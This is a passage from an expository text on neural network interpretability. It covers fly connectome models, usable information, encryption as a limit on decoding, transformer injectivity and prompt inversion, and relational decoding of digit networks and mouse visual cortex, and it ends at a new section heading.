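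### Predicting activity from the fly's wiring

A connectome maps the connections among neurons, but it doesn't show how active the neurons are or how strongly each one responds to its inputs. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to infer these properties by assuming that a circuit performs a particular task.

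They modelled the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron's voltage decays towards a resting level and responds to input from other neurons. The input from neuron j to neuron i is

s = α × σ × N × f(V_j),

where N is the number of synapses (contact points) between them and σ is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition. V_j is the voltage of the sending neuron, and f turns it into an output that can't fall below zero. The microscope images supplied N. Data on gene activity supplied most of the signs, with guesses for a minority of cell types. The remaining factor, α, is the strength of a single synapse and was unknown, but the researchers assumed that it is the same for every connection between the same two cell types. Ten synapses from a cell of type Mi1 to one of type T4 are therefore exactly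 twice as strong as five.

The following table shows how much these assumptions and measurements reduce the number of unknown values.

| What the model takes as given | Unknown values |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Neurons of the same type share their properties and pattern of inputs | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no further than five columns of the fly's eye | 384,605 |
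| Only the 604 observed pairings of cell types exist | about 55,000 |
| Connection strength is proportional to synapse count | 734 |

The connectome accounts for the last two steps, which reduce the number of unknowns about 500-fold. The earlier and larger reduction comes from assuming that the circuit repeats regularly across the eye and that connections are local.

Lappalainen and colleagues set the 734 values by training the model to estimate the direction and speed of movement at each point in clips from *Sintel*, an animated film. A small additional network translated the neurons' activity into these estimates. This network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies.

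The researchers trained 50 such models and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter, others to light getting dimmer. The models' median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the cells providing their input are not direction-selective. But the models made some errors, including in the best group, where Tm4 cells responded to a brief flash with the wrong sign.

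In the trained model, a T4 cell that detects upward motion receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and delayed inhibition from above. An upward-moving edge reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. A downward-moving edge reaches the area above first, so the delayed inhibition coincides with the excitation and weakens the response. This mechanism agrees with experiments on real flies.

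The models received the signs, the cell types and the task as well as the connectivity, although Lappalainen and colleagues describe the prediction as using measurements of "only the connectivity". Some tests removed part of this information. Models with the wiring and signs intact but random values for the unknown properties predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light well, but direction selectivity poorly. Models trained on the task with only the connections among cell types, not individual cells, also predicted poorly. Models given individual connections without synapse counts could predict that a cell is selective for direction, but not which direction it prefers.

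Even the full set of constraints left more than one solution. The T4 cells that should prefer upward motion did so in one group of models, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the upward and downward solutions differed by less than half a per cent. In the downward group, two types of input cell, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their preferences for brighter and dimmer light. Earlier experiments had established the real preferences of all three cell types, so Lappalainen and colleagues could check that the models with the right T4 direction also had the right Mi4 and Mi9 preferences.

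Fly circuits may suit this approach unusually well because their neurons have few connections. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, then trained copies on the same task, giving them the original wiring but not the connection strengths. When the networks had 10% of the possible connections, the median correlation between a unit's activity in the original and in the copy was 0.85. With 80%, it fell to 0.38. When the copies were also given rough estimates of the strengths, the median correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density.

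### What the wiring leaves open

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how many recordings it takes to remove the ambiguity. They built "teacher" networks to stand in for brains, and "student" networks that shared a teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how easily each one responds. They trained each student to match the activity of some of its teacher's neurons and checked its predictions for the rest.

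A three-neuron example shows why this can work. Neuron A excites B with strength 1, and B excites C with strength 2. B's activity is ReLU(A − θ), where θ is a threshold that the wiring doesn't show, and C's activity equals its input. If A is 1, B is active when θ is 0.5 but silent when θ is 1.5. We can find θ by recording C, without recording B. If C is 3 when A is 2, B must be 1.5 and θ must be 0.5. Without the wiring, a C of 3 could equally mean that B is 1 and its connection to C has a strength of 3.

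In the students, recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the others well above chance, but students without the wiring failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. The minimum number of recordings depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly how many independent patterns it combines), not on the size of the network. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also tested networks based on two real fly circuits, one for movement in larvae and one for the sense of direction in adults. Their theory indicates which neurons are most useful to record next.

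Recordings have a corresponding gap if they cover only part of a circuit. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) gives an example with two recorded neurons. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 directly and inhibits it indirectly through a hidden third neuron. Adding a fourth neuron produces almost the same measured interaction if the properties of the other neurons change to compensate. Someone who records only neurons 1 and 2 can't easily tell which circuit they belong to. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, tries to reduce this problem by combining recording sessions that cover different subsets of neurons.

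Two systems that behave alike may also respond differently when disturbed. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes neurons that behave alike in isolation but have different internal properties, and so respond unpredictably to the same disturbance. Knowledge of the biology can help predict such responses. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues fitted models to recordings and tested them on interventions not included in the fitting data. Models with biological constraints were more robust than generic ones.

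Some researchers infer function from wiring without training a model on a task. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly's visual connectome to predict that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, with each type responding to edges at particular angles. This is a hypothesis that only recordings can confirm. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* shows that the same wiring can be read in very different ways. Earlier analyses had found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly brain, which could mean that signals spread widely. A simulation of the brain's dynamics instead suggested that small groups of neurons work largely independently. Deciding between these readings requires disturbing real neurons and measuring how far the effect travels.

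### Access to artificial networks

Neuroscientists usually have to accept less precise timing to record more neurons, and repeating a stimulus does not reproduce exactly the same activity. Data sets that combine activity and wiring are still scarce. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes one that covers nearly 12,000 mouse neurons. By contrast, the smallest version of GPT-2 has about 37,000 MLP units, and anyone with a laptop can read all their activations on any text. The same input gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. A researcher can also change one activation, observe the effect, restore the original value and try another.

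An artificial network's weights are known exactly, so researchers can get its activity by running it instead of predicting it from the wiring. Their research starts with what Lappalainen and colleagues built for the fly, a working model in which every value is visible.

Jonas and Kording also started with perfect access, including noiseless data and unlimited lesions, so such access doesn't guarantee an explanation. But researchers who study language models have control over the input, which the chip study lacked. They can compare runs on "good" and "not good" to isolate a single difference, and copy an activation from one run into the other to see whether the output changes.

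Language model researchers have less prior knowledge than fly researchers about the task each part of a network performs. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, but this describes the task of the whole network, not of any particular part. Lappalainen and colleagues could assign motion detection to a specific set of neurons because earlier research on flies had linked those neurons to motion. For an arbitrary layer of a language model, researchers usually have to work out what the layer contributes before they can ask how it does it.

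## Information that is present but cannot be read without a decoder

An interpreter may fail to find a property in a network's state because the state holds no information about it, or because the information is in a form that the interpreter's methods can't read. Telling these cases apart requires two measures of information.

### Mutual information and usable information

Mutual information, I(X; Y), is how much knowing a state X reduces the average uncertainty about a property Y. It measures only whether the information is there, because its definition assumes an ideal observer with unlimited computing power. If Y is a fair coin toss and X determines the result, the mutual information is 1 bit, however much computation it takes to work out Y from X.

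Processing a variable X can't increase its mutual information with another variable Y. This is the data processing inequality, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t, and it holds because anyone who can predict Y from t(X) can predict it equally well from X by computing t first. Each layer's states in a network are a function of the previous layer's states, so going deeper never adds mutual information about anything. But the purpose of the layers is to make things like the object in a photograph easier to predict than they were from the raw pixels.

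Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore replaced the ideal observer with a limited one. They fix a class V of permitted decoders, such as all linear ones. Each decoder f takes a state x and returns a probability for every possible value y. The surprise that remains is the lowest average that any decoder in the class can reach:

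H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all f in V.

H_V(Y) is defined like H_V(Y | X), except that the decoders receive an empty input instead of the state. Usable information is the difference, I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The definition requires that decoders be able to ignore the state, so usable information is never negative on average. It can be negative for a single example, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, when a model would have predicted better without the input. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed spread of errors, it equals the amount of variance explained. Mutual information is very hard to estimate for states with many dimensions, but Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error for usable information when V is simple enough.

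Processing can raise usable information because the permitted decoders may not be able to do that processing themselves. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any more. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse situation, in which a representation encodes a property so non-linearly that mutual information is high but usable information is low.

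### The one-time pad

The one-time pad, a cipher, illustrates both measures with single bits. Let the message m and the key k be independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. The state is s = m XOR k, which is 1 if m and k differ and 0 if they are equal. If s is 1, m could be 1 and k 0, or m could be 0 and k 1, with equal probability. If s is 0, m and k are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1. The state therefore carries 0 bits about the message without the key and 1 bit with it, since m = s XOR k.

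| What the decoder receives | Mutual information with m | Usable by a linear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| k | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| s and k | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| s, k and (s − k)² | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the third row, the linear decoder computes a weighted sum of s and k. Each has a 50% chance of being 1 whether m is 0 or 1, so no choice of weights predicts m better than guessing. Adding (s − k)² as an input raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1, even though (s − k)² contains no information that wasn't already in s and k.

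No decoder can help in the first row. Xu and colleagues write that perfect secrecy is essentially impossible against an adversary with unlimited computing power, except with the one-time pad, because its key is as long as the message and completely random. Both conditions matter. If the key is 1 in 90% of cases, s alone carries 0.53 bits about m. If the same key is used for two messages, s₁ XOR s₂ equals m₁ XOR m₂, which reveals whether the messages are the same.

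An unknown coordinate system can act much like an encryption key. If someone applies a secret, uniformly random rotation to one vector from the residual stream, the result points in a random direction and reveals only the original's length. If they apply the same rotation to many vectors, the angles between them are also preserved, just as comparing two messages encrypted with the same key reveals something about them.

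### Encrypted computation

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but decrypting it takes a secret key. The encrypted message and the public key together determine the original, since otherwise the owner of the secret key couldn't recover it reliably. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore find the message by trying every possibility. Xu and colleagues give the example of text encrypted with RSA, a widely used public-key cipher. The encrypted text has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, but its usable information for ordinary language-processing programs is close to zero until someone decrypts it.

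Homomorphic encryption also allows computation on encrypted data. A miniature version of RSA, for example, can multiply encrypted numbers. It encrypts a number by raising it to the third power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. This turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. The product of 8 and 31 is 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, and 17 is the encryption of 8, or 2 × 4. Whoever does the multiplication doesn't need to know the original numbers. Anyone can break this miniature version by trying all the possible messages, but real RSA divides by numbers several hundred digits long, which makes that infeasible. Fully homomorphic schemes can both add and multiply, which is enough to run any program. They also mix in fresh randomness, so that two encryptions of the same number look unrelated.

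Nobody has proved that homomorphic encryption schemes are secure. jessicata (2025) notes in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that a proof would require showing that P ≠ NP, an open problem about which computations are feasible. But researchers generally believe that secure schemes exist, including ones that would withstand quantum computers.

If someone ran a neural network under this kind of encryption, an interpreter could have the layout, the wiring and every number at every step, and still be unable to tell one input from another. A larger recording wouldn't help, because comparing the encrypted states reveals no similarities among the unencrypted ones.

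### Transformer states are almost always unique to their input

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost all weights, an ordinary transformer maps any two different prompts to different states at the last token, so that state retains all the information in the prompt. This holds even though several of the transformer's operations discard information when taken separately. For example, normalisation removes a vector's length, and attention mixes many tokens into one vector.

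The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the weights. If the activation functions are smooth ones such as tanh or GELU, this function is analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of hitting. So a single choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to prove that randomly drawn weights separate them with probability one.

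Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give two different prompts different final states. If the prompts differ at the last position, they switch off the layers, so that the state is just the last token's embedding plus its position embedding. If the first difference comes earlier, they set one attention head to copy information from that token. Random initial weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one. Training doesn't undo this. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weight space, but it can't flatten the region onto the measure-zero set where the prompts collide, except at weights that themselves form a set of measure zero.

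The toy transformer has no position encoding, so "good" and "good good" both lead to the final state (0, 4). A mixture of identical vectors is the same vector, however many there are, so no choice of weights can give these two prompts different final states. Rotary position encoding alone doesn't fix this for prompts that repeat one token, because it only changes the proportions of the mixture. Adding a special token at the start of the text, as many models do, makes such prompts distinguishable.

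The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers in its last state. At 16 bits each, these numbers can form 2¹²²⁸⁸ states, but about 2¹⁵⁹⁹² prompts fill the model's limit of 1,024 tokens. Some prompts must share a state in 16-bit arithmetic, although nearly all prompts of this length are gibberish and nobody is likely to come across such a pair.

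Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, program code and other sources, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. For a harder test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states and compared as many as 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions there either, nor any after rounding the weights of several models to four or eight bits.

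This is good evidence that the state preserves the input, but limited evidence of what the network has learned. A state that determines the text has full mutual information with everything the text determines. For example, the state after "Is 9,991 prime?" determines the answer (no, because 97 × 103 = 9,991) whether or not the network can do arithmetic. This is also true of an untrained network, since the theorem holds for random initial weights. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes don't fail because information is missing. By the same reasoning, a sufficiently powerful decoder could succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

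### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues used the result to build SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the states at every position in one layer. Each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. Suppose the toy network's final states are (5, −20) at the first token and (3, −2) at the second. SIPIT runs the network on "not" and gets (5, −20), which matches the first state. It then tries "not not", but the second state is again (5, −20), which does not match. Next it tries "not good" and gets (3, −2), which matches, so this is the prompt.

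Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁴⁵ texts, but SIPIT never has to test more than 320,000 candidates because it recovers one token at a time. It usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B, which has a vocabulary of this size, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary and recovered every token. On GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with more than an hour when it tried the tokens in random order. An attacker can't break a cipher this way, because there's no way to confirm a guess about one piece of the key before moving on to the next.

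SIPIT needs the model's weights because it tests each candidate by running the model on it. Someone who had only the states would have nothing to compare them with. SIPIT also needs the states at all positions. According to the theorem, the last state determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state alone.

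Even perfect recovery of the input doesn't reveal what the model computed from it. SIPIT would correctly recover the input "not superb" from the toy network's states. A reader would take that phrase as criticism, but the network scores it +4.4, which means praise.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower method that shows where recovery is difficult. For each position in GPT-2, they start with an arbitrary vector in place of the token's embedding and adjust it until the model produces the observed state. They then look up the nearest real tokens and test them. The method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They attribute the improvement to the longer list of candidates, though in another test doubling the steps alone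 had already raised the rate to about 84%. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt exactly and was at least 27 times faster.

Most errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the adjusted vector leads to the wrong neighbour. Names, technical terms and digits are more isolated and easier to recover. The method can also detect its own mistakes without the original text, because a wrong token produces a state that clearly does not match. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that anyone who stores or transmits these states should consider them as sensitive as the text.

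Even without encryption, a prompt that the evidence uniquely determines can be hard to find. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instructed a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They extend the uniqueness result from internal states to output probabilities, which implies that, with unlimited data, no other instruction would fit the numbers as well as the true one. But they know of no way to search all possible instructions. Seven standard search methods never produced an instruction that named the animal. Their own method did so in 18 of 20 attempts, and it found a paraphrase of the original.

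### Six levels of claim

"Decodable" can therefore mean different things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of claim about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence. The toy transformer can illustrate these levels, with the occurrence of "not" as the feature.

| Claim | What it requires | In the toy transformer |
|---|---|---|
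| Encoded | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the state than without it | The first number of the final state is 3 after "not good" and 0 after "good" |
| Accessible | A decoder of a stated class reads the feature to a stated accuracy | Checking whether that number is above 1 is enough |
| Identified | Samples of states reveal the feature's direction, up to order, sign and scale | Two states aren't enough to single out the first coordinate |
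| Substitutable | Later behaviour stays the same when a reconstruction replaces the state | A reconstruction of the final state could drop the first number, because the readout ignores it |
| Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route | Setting the first number to 0 before the MLP layer moves the score from −2 to +4 |
| Mechanistically faithful | The account predicts results that nobody used to construct it | "Reverse the sign" fits "not good" but fails on "not superb" |

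Shi and colleagues stress that each level doesn't necessarily imply the one before it. As the fourth row shows, a reconstruction can preserve the network's behaviour but lose a feature that the state encodes.

The second level depends heavily on the decoder. Shi and colleagues consider two features, each either 0 or 1, that are stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) is wrong only when both features are 1. If each feature is 1 in 1% of cases, this decoder explains 99% of the variance in each, while the best linear decoder explains 50%. A mediocre score from a linear probe would therefore be poor evidence that the network doesn't encode the features.

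SIPIT makes the input text accessible to anyone who can run the model, but it doesn't establish anything at the four levels below accessibility in the table. A homomorphically encrypted state encodes its message, but without the key the message isn't accessible to any known efficient decoder. The one-time pad's state doesn't encode the message without the key.

### Can a complete physical record hide a mind?

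In the essay, jessicata uses encryption to ask how much a complete description of a physical system reveals. The argument assumes that a computer program, such as a brain simulation, can be conscious, and that each physical state of the world corresponds to exactly one set of mental states. In a case that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson originally proposed, someone encrypts the program homomorphically and keeps the key next to the computer. Decrypting the output gives the same results as before, so the encryption seems to be just another layer of software, and it would be strange if it had removed the mind.

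Moving the decryption key a centimetre further from an encrypted mind shouldn't change whether the mind has beliefs about its own experience, and neither should moving the key a light year away in small steps. Destroying the key at that distance shouldn't change this either, unless a mind can depend on remote events that have no effect on it. So the mind should still have these beliefs after the key is destroyed, but an observer who knew the complete physical state of the universe couldn't work them out in any feasible time.

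According to jessicata, three options follow. The mind's beliefs may be infeasible to compute even from a complete description of reality. Reality may have more computing power than physics does. Or reality may contain information beyond the physical facts. The first option seems least intuitive to jessicata, who favours the other two but is unsure what to think. Either of those two would make strict physicalism false.

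J Bostock, a commenter, found the first option the most intuitive and saw no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should make its contents easy to compute. This reply seems right. A large number determines its prime factors, however long they take to find, and nobody concludes that the factors are something additional to the number. In the discussion, jessicata's main answer is that the first option leaves the beliefs without a place in reality, although the mind has them. But the encrypted computer does carry out the mind's computation and lacks only the decryption, which the mind doesn't need.

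Another commenter, Adele Lopez, suggested leaving consciousness out and considering a simulated robot that "knows" facts about its surroundings through its sensors. She argued that many mappings from physical states to such knowledge would fit, and that in practice we can choose among them by their complexity. The one-time pad shows why we need some restriction of this kind. If the state s is 0, the key 0 gives the message 0 and the key 1 gives the message 1, so anyone who can pick the key afterwards can read any message into any state.

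Only the robot version matters for interpreting a network, and it doesn't depend on any view about physicalism. An observer with complete access to a system can have all the information that determines what it computes, yet have no practical way to work it out.

### Are trained networks readable?

None of this shows that ordinary trained networks resemble encrypted ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks which generalise contain explanations that researchers can extract. To do well on new inputs, a network has to exploit regularities in its training data, and regularities make data compressible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's movements. A network that generalises must contain some structure of this sort, whereas one trained on random labels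 can only memorise them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation of this structure to have intermediate values that match the network's activations at each layer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people could understand the structure, a view they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a system that has learned explanatory knowledge, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The alternative is that networks depend on "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into human terms. Both forms apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They consider the weak form essential to the success of interpretability research, but state that they do not argue for its truth.

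The argument from generalisation gives the conjecture only limited support. An encrypted version of a short program handles new inputs as well as the original does, once its user decrypts the results. It also has a short description, the program and the key, but nobody can find that structure without the key. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves remark that compressing a file doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand.

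There are better reasons to think that trained networks are different. Researchers have already extracted algorithms from some of them, such as one for modular addition, although these are mostly small networks with simple tasks. A network's own layers also have to use its states, and they do so with a limited number of matrix multiplications and simple functions, without a secret key outside the weights. The rest of the network is therefore a decoder of known and manageable size for whatever information the network uses. People may not understand how this decoder works, but reading the state doesn't require a missing key.

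Ordinary training is unlikely to produce strong encryption by accident. Gradient descent finds solutions through many small improvements, but a good cipher allows none, because a key with even one wrong bit produces noise. This conclusion is much less certain for a network whose makers deliberately hid some of its behaviour.

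## Reading content from the relations among neurons or states

A network's own layers can decode its states, but only for someone who has the whole network. Someone who has only unlabelled vectors, and doesn't know what any coordinate stands for, can still compare the vectors with each other. *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons* (Lässig, 2026) traces this approach to Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who proposed in 1970 that a representation can look nothing like its object, as long as similar objects have similar representations. If so, an interpreter could set aside the coordinates, make a table of how similar each pair of vectors is, and match it to a table whose entries have names.

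### Matching triangles

Suppose a triangle has corners A, B and C, with AB = 3, BC = 4 and CA = 5. Someone copies it onto another sheet at a different angle and numbers the corners in an unknown order. On the copy, the distance is 5 between corners 1 and 2, 3 between 2 and 3, and 4 between 1 and 3. The sides of length 4 and 5 meet at corner 1, so it must be C. Likewise, corner 2 must be A and corner 3 must be B, so only one of the six possible ways to name the corners fits.

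If the sides are AB = 3, BC = 4 and CA = 4, we can still find C, where the two longer sides meet. But swapping A and B leaves every distance the same, so we can't tell them apart however precisely we measure. If CA is 4.1 instead, there is only one exact match, but a measurement error of 0.1 could hide it. Small errors matter less when the sides differ clearly. For example, a copy with sides of 3.2, 4.1 and 4.7 still fits the 3–4–5 triangle best in only one way.

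The names come from the first triangle, which serves as the reference. Without that triangle, we could still find the corner opposite the longest side, but we would not know that it is called B.

For a neural network, the corresponding table is the Gram matrix of its neurons or states, which a rotation of the coordinates leaves unchanged.

### Digit classifiers with scrambled outputs

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested the idea on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 units and 10 output neurons (one per digit). Lässig scrambled the order of the output neurons, treated each one's 50 incoming weights as a vector, and computed the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) for each pair. The task was to work out from these similarities which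 neuron stood for which digit.

To build a reference, Lässig averaged the similarity tables of five networks whose output order was known. For each of ten test networks, a program then tried all 10! = 3,628,800 orderings and chose the one that minimised

‖G_ref − P G_test Pᵀ‖,

where G_ref and G_test are the two tables and P reorders the neurons. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries.

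In a second method, Lässig trained a transformer to name a neuron from the similarity table. The training data came from 800 networks with known labels.

| Networks | Digits found by matching | Digits found by trained decoder | Distance of pixel from centre (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 10% | about 0 |
| Standard training | 38% | 25% | 0.844 |
| Training with dropout | 100% | 75% | 0.695 |

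Guessing would find 10% of the digits. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training (20% of them here), hardly changed how well the networks classified digits but made a large difference to the matching. In a dropout-trained network, the correct ordering fitted the reference much better than any other. In a standard network, many wrong orderings fitted almost as well, as with the triangle whose sides are 3, 4 and 4.1. Lässig suggests that dropout makes the neurons for similar digits rely on similar hidden units, which would give the table a more distinctive pattern.

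When Lässig kept only two output neurons from the dropout-trained networks, matching was right half the time, the same as guessing, because the single similarity between two neurons is the same in either order. Accuracy relative to chance rose with each added neuron. The trained decoder also did much worse when it received only one neuron's similarities to the others, without the similarities among those others. A neuron's nine similarities are hard to interpret without knowing which neurons they refer to, and the rest of the table helps identify those neurons.

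The last column of the table above concerns the input neurons. There are far too many orderings of 784 neurons to try, so Lässig used only the trained decoder. It predicted only a pixel's distance from the centre of the image, and R² is the share of the variation in that distance that its predictions explain. Lässig describes the result as decoding spatial position, but all four corner pixels are equally far from the centre, so even a decoder with a perfect score couldn't tell them apart.

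The high scores may also have a simple explanation. Pixels near the edge of these images are almost always blank, and training barely changes the weights on an input that is almost always zero. A decoder could therefore do fairly well just by distinguishing trained weights from nearly random ones.

### Do the relations alone fix the content?

Both methods depended on labels from other networks, although Lässig concludes from the perfect score that relational structure alone "completely determines what each neuron represents". The similarities determine which neuron in one network corresponds to which neuron in another, and the reference supplies the labels. If someone swapped the labels "3" and "8" throughout the reference, the matching would fit exactly as well and return the swapped labels.

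Lässig anticipates the objection that these methods are external decoders, and replies that they discover a pattern already present in the networks, unlike an invented convention such as the JPEG image format. This is partly right. Unlike a one-time pad, which needs a new key for every message, one reference made from five networks correctly identified all the output neurons in ten others, so the agreement must come from the networks themselves. References also worked well across networks with different hidden layers (two of 50 units, two of 25, or one of 100).

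The reply shows that the match isn't arbitrary, but the match may still need outside information. Lässig acknowledges measuring how ambiguous the interpretation (I) remains given both the representation (R) and its context (C), H(I | R, C), instead of given the representation alone, H(I | R). The context includes the data set, the architecture and the kind of property to decode.

Lässig thinks this limit is practical, partly because a decoder could use the similarities to distinguish networks that had learned digits from those that had learned clothing. It was correct for 99.8% of networks trained with dropout and 84.3% of standard ones. A universal decoder, trained on many kinds of network, might therefore infer the context as well. But that decoder would have learned from labelled networks too, so its weights would contain the reference.

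### Preferred orientations in the mouse visual cortex

In the 2026 study, Lässig applied a similar method to real neurons. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges or stripes at a particular angle, called their preferred orientation. The main data came from MICrONS, a project that recorded neurons in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. Of the 12,894 neurons in the data set, 5,287 had a clear enough preference to use as a label.

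All the neurons had responded to the same film clips. Lässig correlated the responses of each pair of neurons and made no further use of the film. A transformer received the correlations among 512 neurons at a time and predicted each neuron's preferred orientation. Lässig trained it on half of the neurons and tested it on the other half.

The average error was 25.4°, compared with 45° for random answers and 41.3° for always giving the single best angle. A linear decoder that received each neuron's own responses, aligned with the film, had an average error of 20.2°. The correlations therefore preserve much of the responses' information about orientation.

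The error varied widely with the neuron's preferred orientation. It was 19° for neurons that prefer nearly horizontal or vertical edges, but near chance for those that prefer diagonals. The decoder correctly identified whether a neuron's preference was closer to horizontal or vertical in 79% of cases, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

Correlations can reveal an absolute angle, which may seem surprising because some tables of correlations fix only the relative angles. Suppose four groups of neurons prefer 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, with invented correlations of 0.3 within a group, 0.1 between groups 45° apart and −0.2 between groups 90° apart. Orientations repeat every 180°, so adding 45° to every label turns 135° into 0° and leaves the table unchanged. Someone with this table could work out which groups are neighbours but not which one prefers vertical edges.

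If the correlation within the 90° group were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the group would stand out, and we could identify it by comparison with a reference in which the 90° group also stands out. In the real data, correlations among primary visual cortex neurons that prefer orientations around 90° were 1.77 times the average within the other groups.

45° and 135° would still be interchangeable if the peak were perfectly symmetrical around 90°, but the real pattern is not. When Lässig averaged the correlations over eight groups of neurons, the true labels matched a labelled reference better than any other labelling did. For single neurons, however, the diagonals remained almost unreadable.

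Lässig tested the explanation by removing the departure from circular symmetry from the averaged table. Matching then could not distinguish among 16 equivalent rotations and reflections of the groups. Using equal numbers of neurons for each orientation raised the decoder's error only slightly, to 26.6°, so the uneven mix of preferences doesn't explain the result. In simulated neurons without the extra correlation, a decoder recovered the order of the orientations but not their absolute angles. Adding the correlation let it recover the angles in all 15 runs.

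There is no direct test of this on the real recordings. Lässig tried to subtract the extra correlation from the decoder's input, but the subtraction used each neuron's true orientation group, which put the answer into the data. The simulation shows that the extra correlation could determine the angles, but not that the decoder relies on it in the cortex.

#### Transfer to unseen animals

The MICrONS result is about new neurons in a familiar brain. Lässig tested new brains using recordings of 33 mice from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection. Correlations in responses to natural films contained almost no information about orientation in these mice, so Lässig used responses to moving stripes instead.

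The decoder failed when given the correlations among neurons from a single unseen mouse. Its average error was 43.0°, while the best constant guess gave 42.5° to 43.9°, depending on which mice Lässig held out. When each set of neurons came from several unseen mice, the error fell to between 35° and 38°. But combining mice this way requires correlating neurons across animals, which is possible only because every mouse saw the same 40 combinations of stripe direction and speed.

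The recordings from individual mice did contain the information, since the same decoder reached an average error of 33.8° on single animals when it used each neuron's own responses instead of its correlations. Lässig attributes the failure partly to the small number of recorded neurons, between 171 and 633 per mouse. Sets of 128 neurons from one mouse overlap heavily, so the decoder has little variety to learn from. Sampling from fewer neurons also increased the error for mixed sets, but by less than restricting each set to one mouse did.

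In another test, the decoder had to predict the position of each neuron's receptive field, the area of the screen to which it responds. For new mice, it could partly predict the average position across the recorded patch of cortex, but not which neuron in the patch responded to which area.

### Translating text embeddings without paired examples

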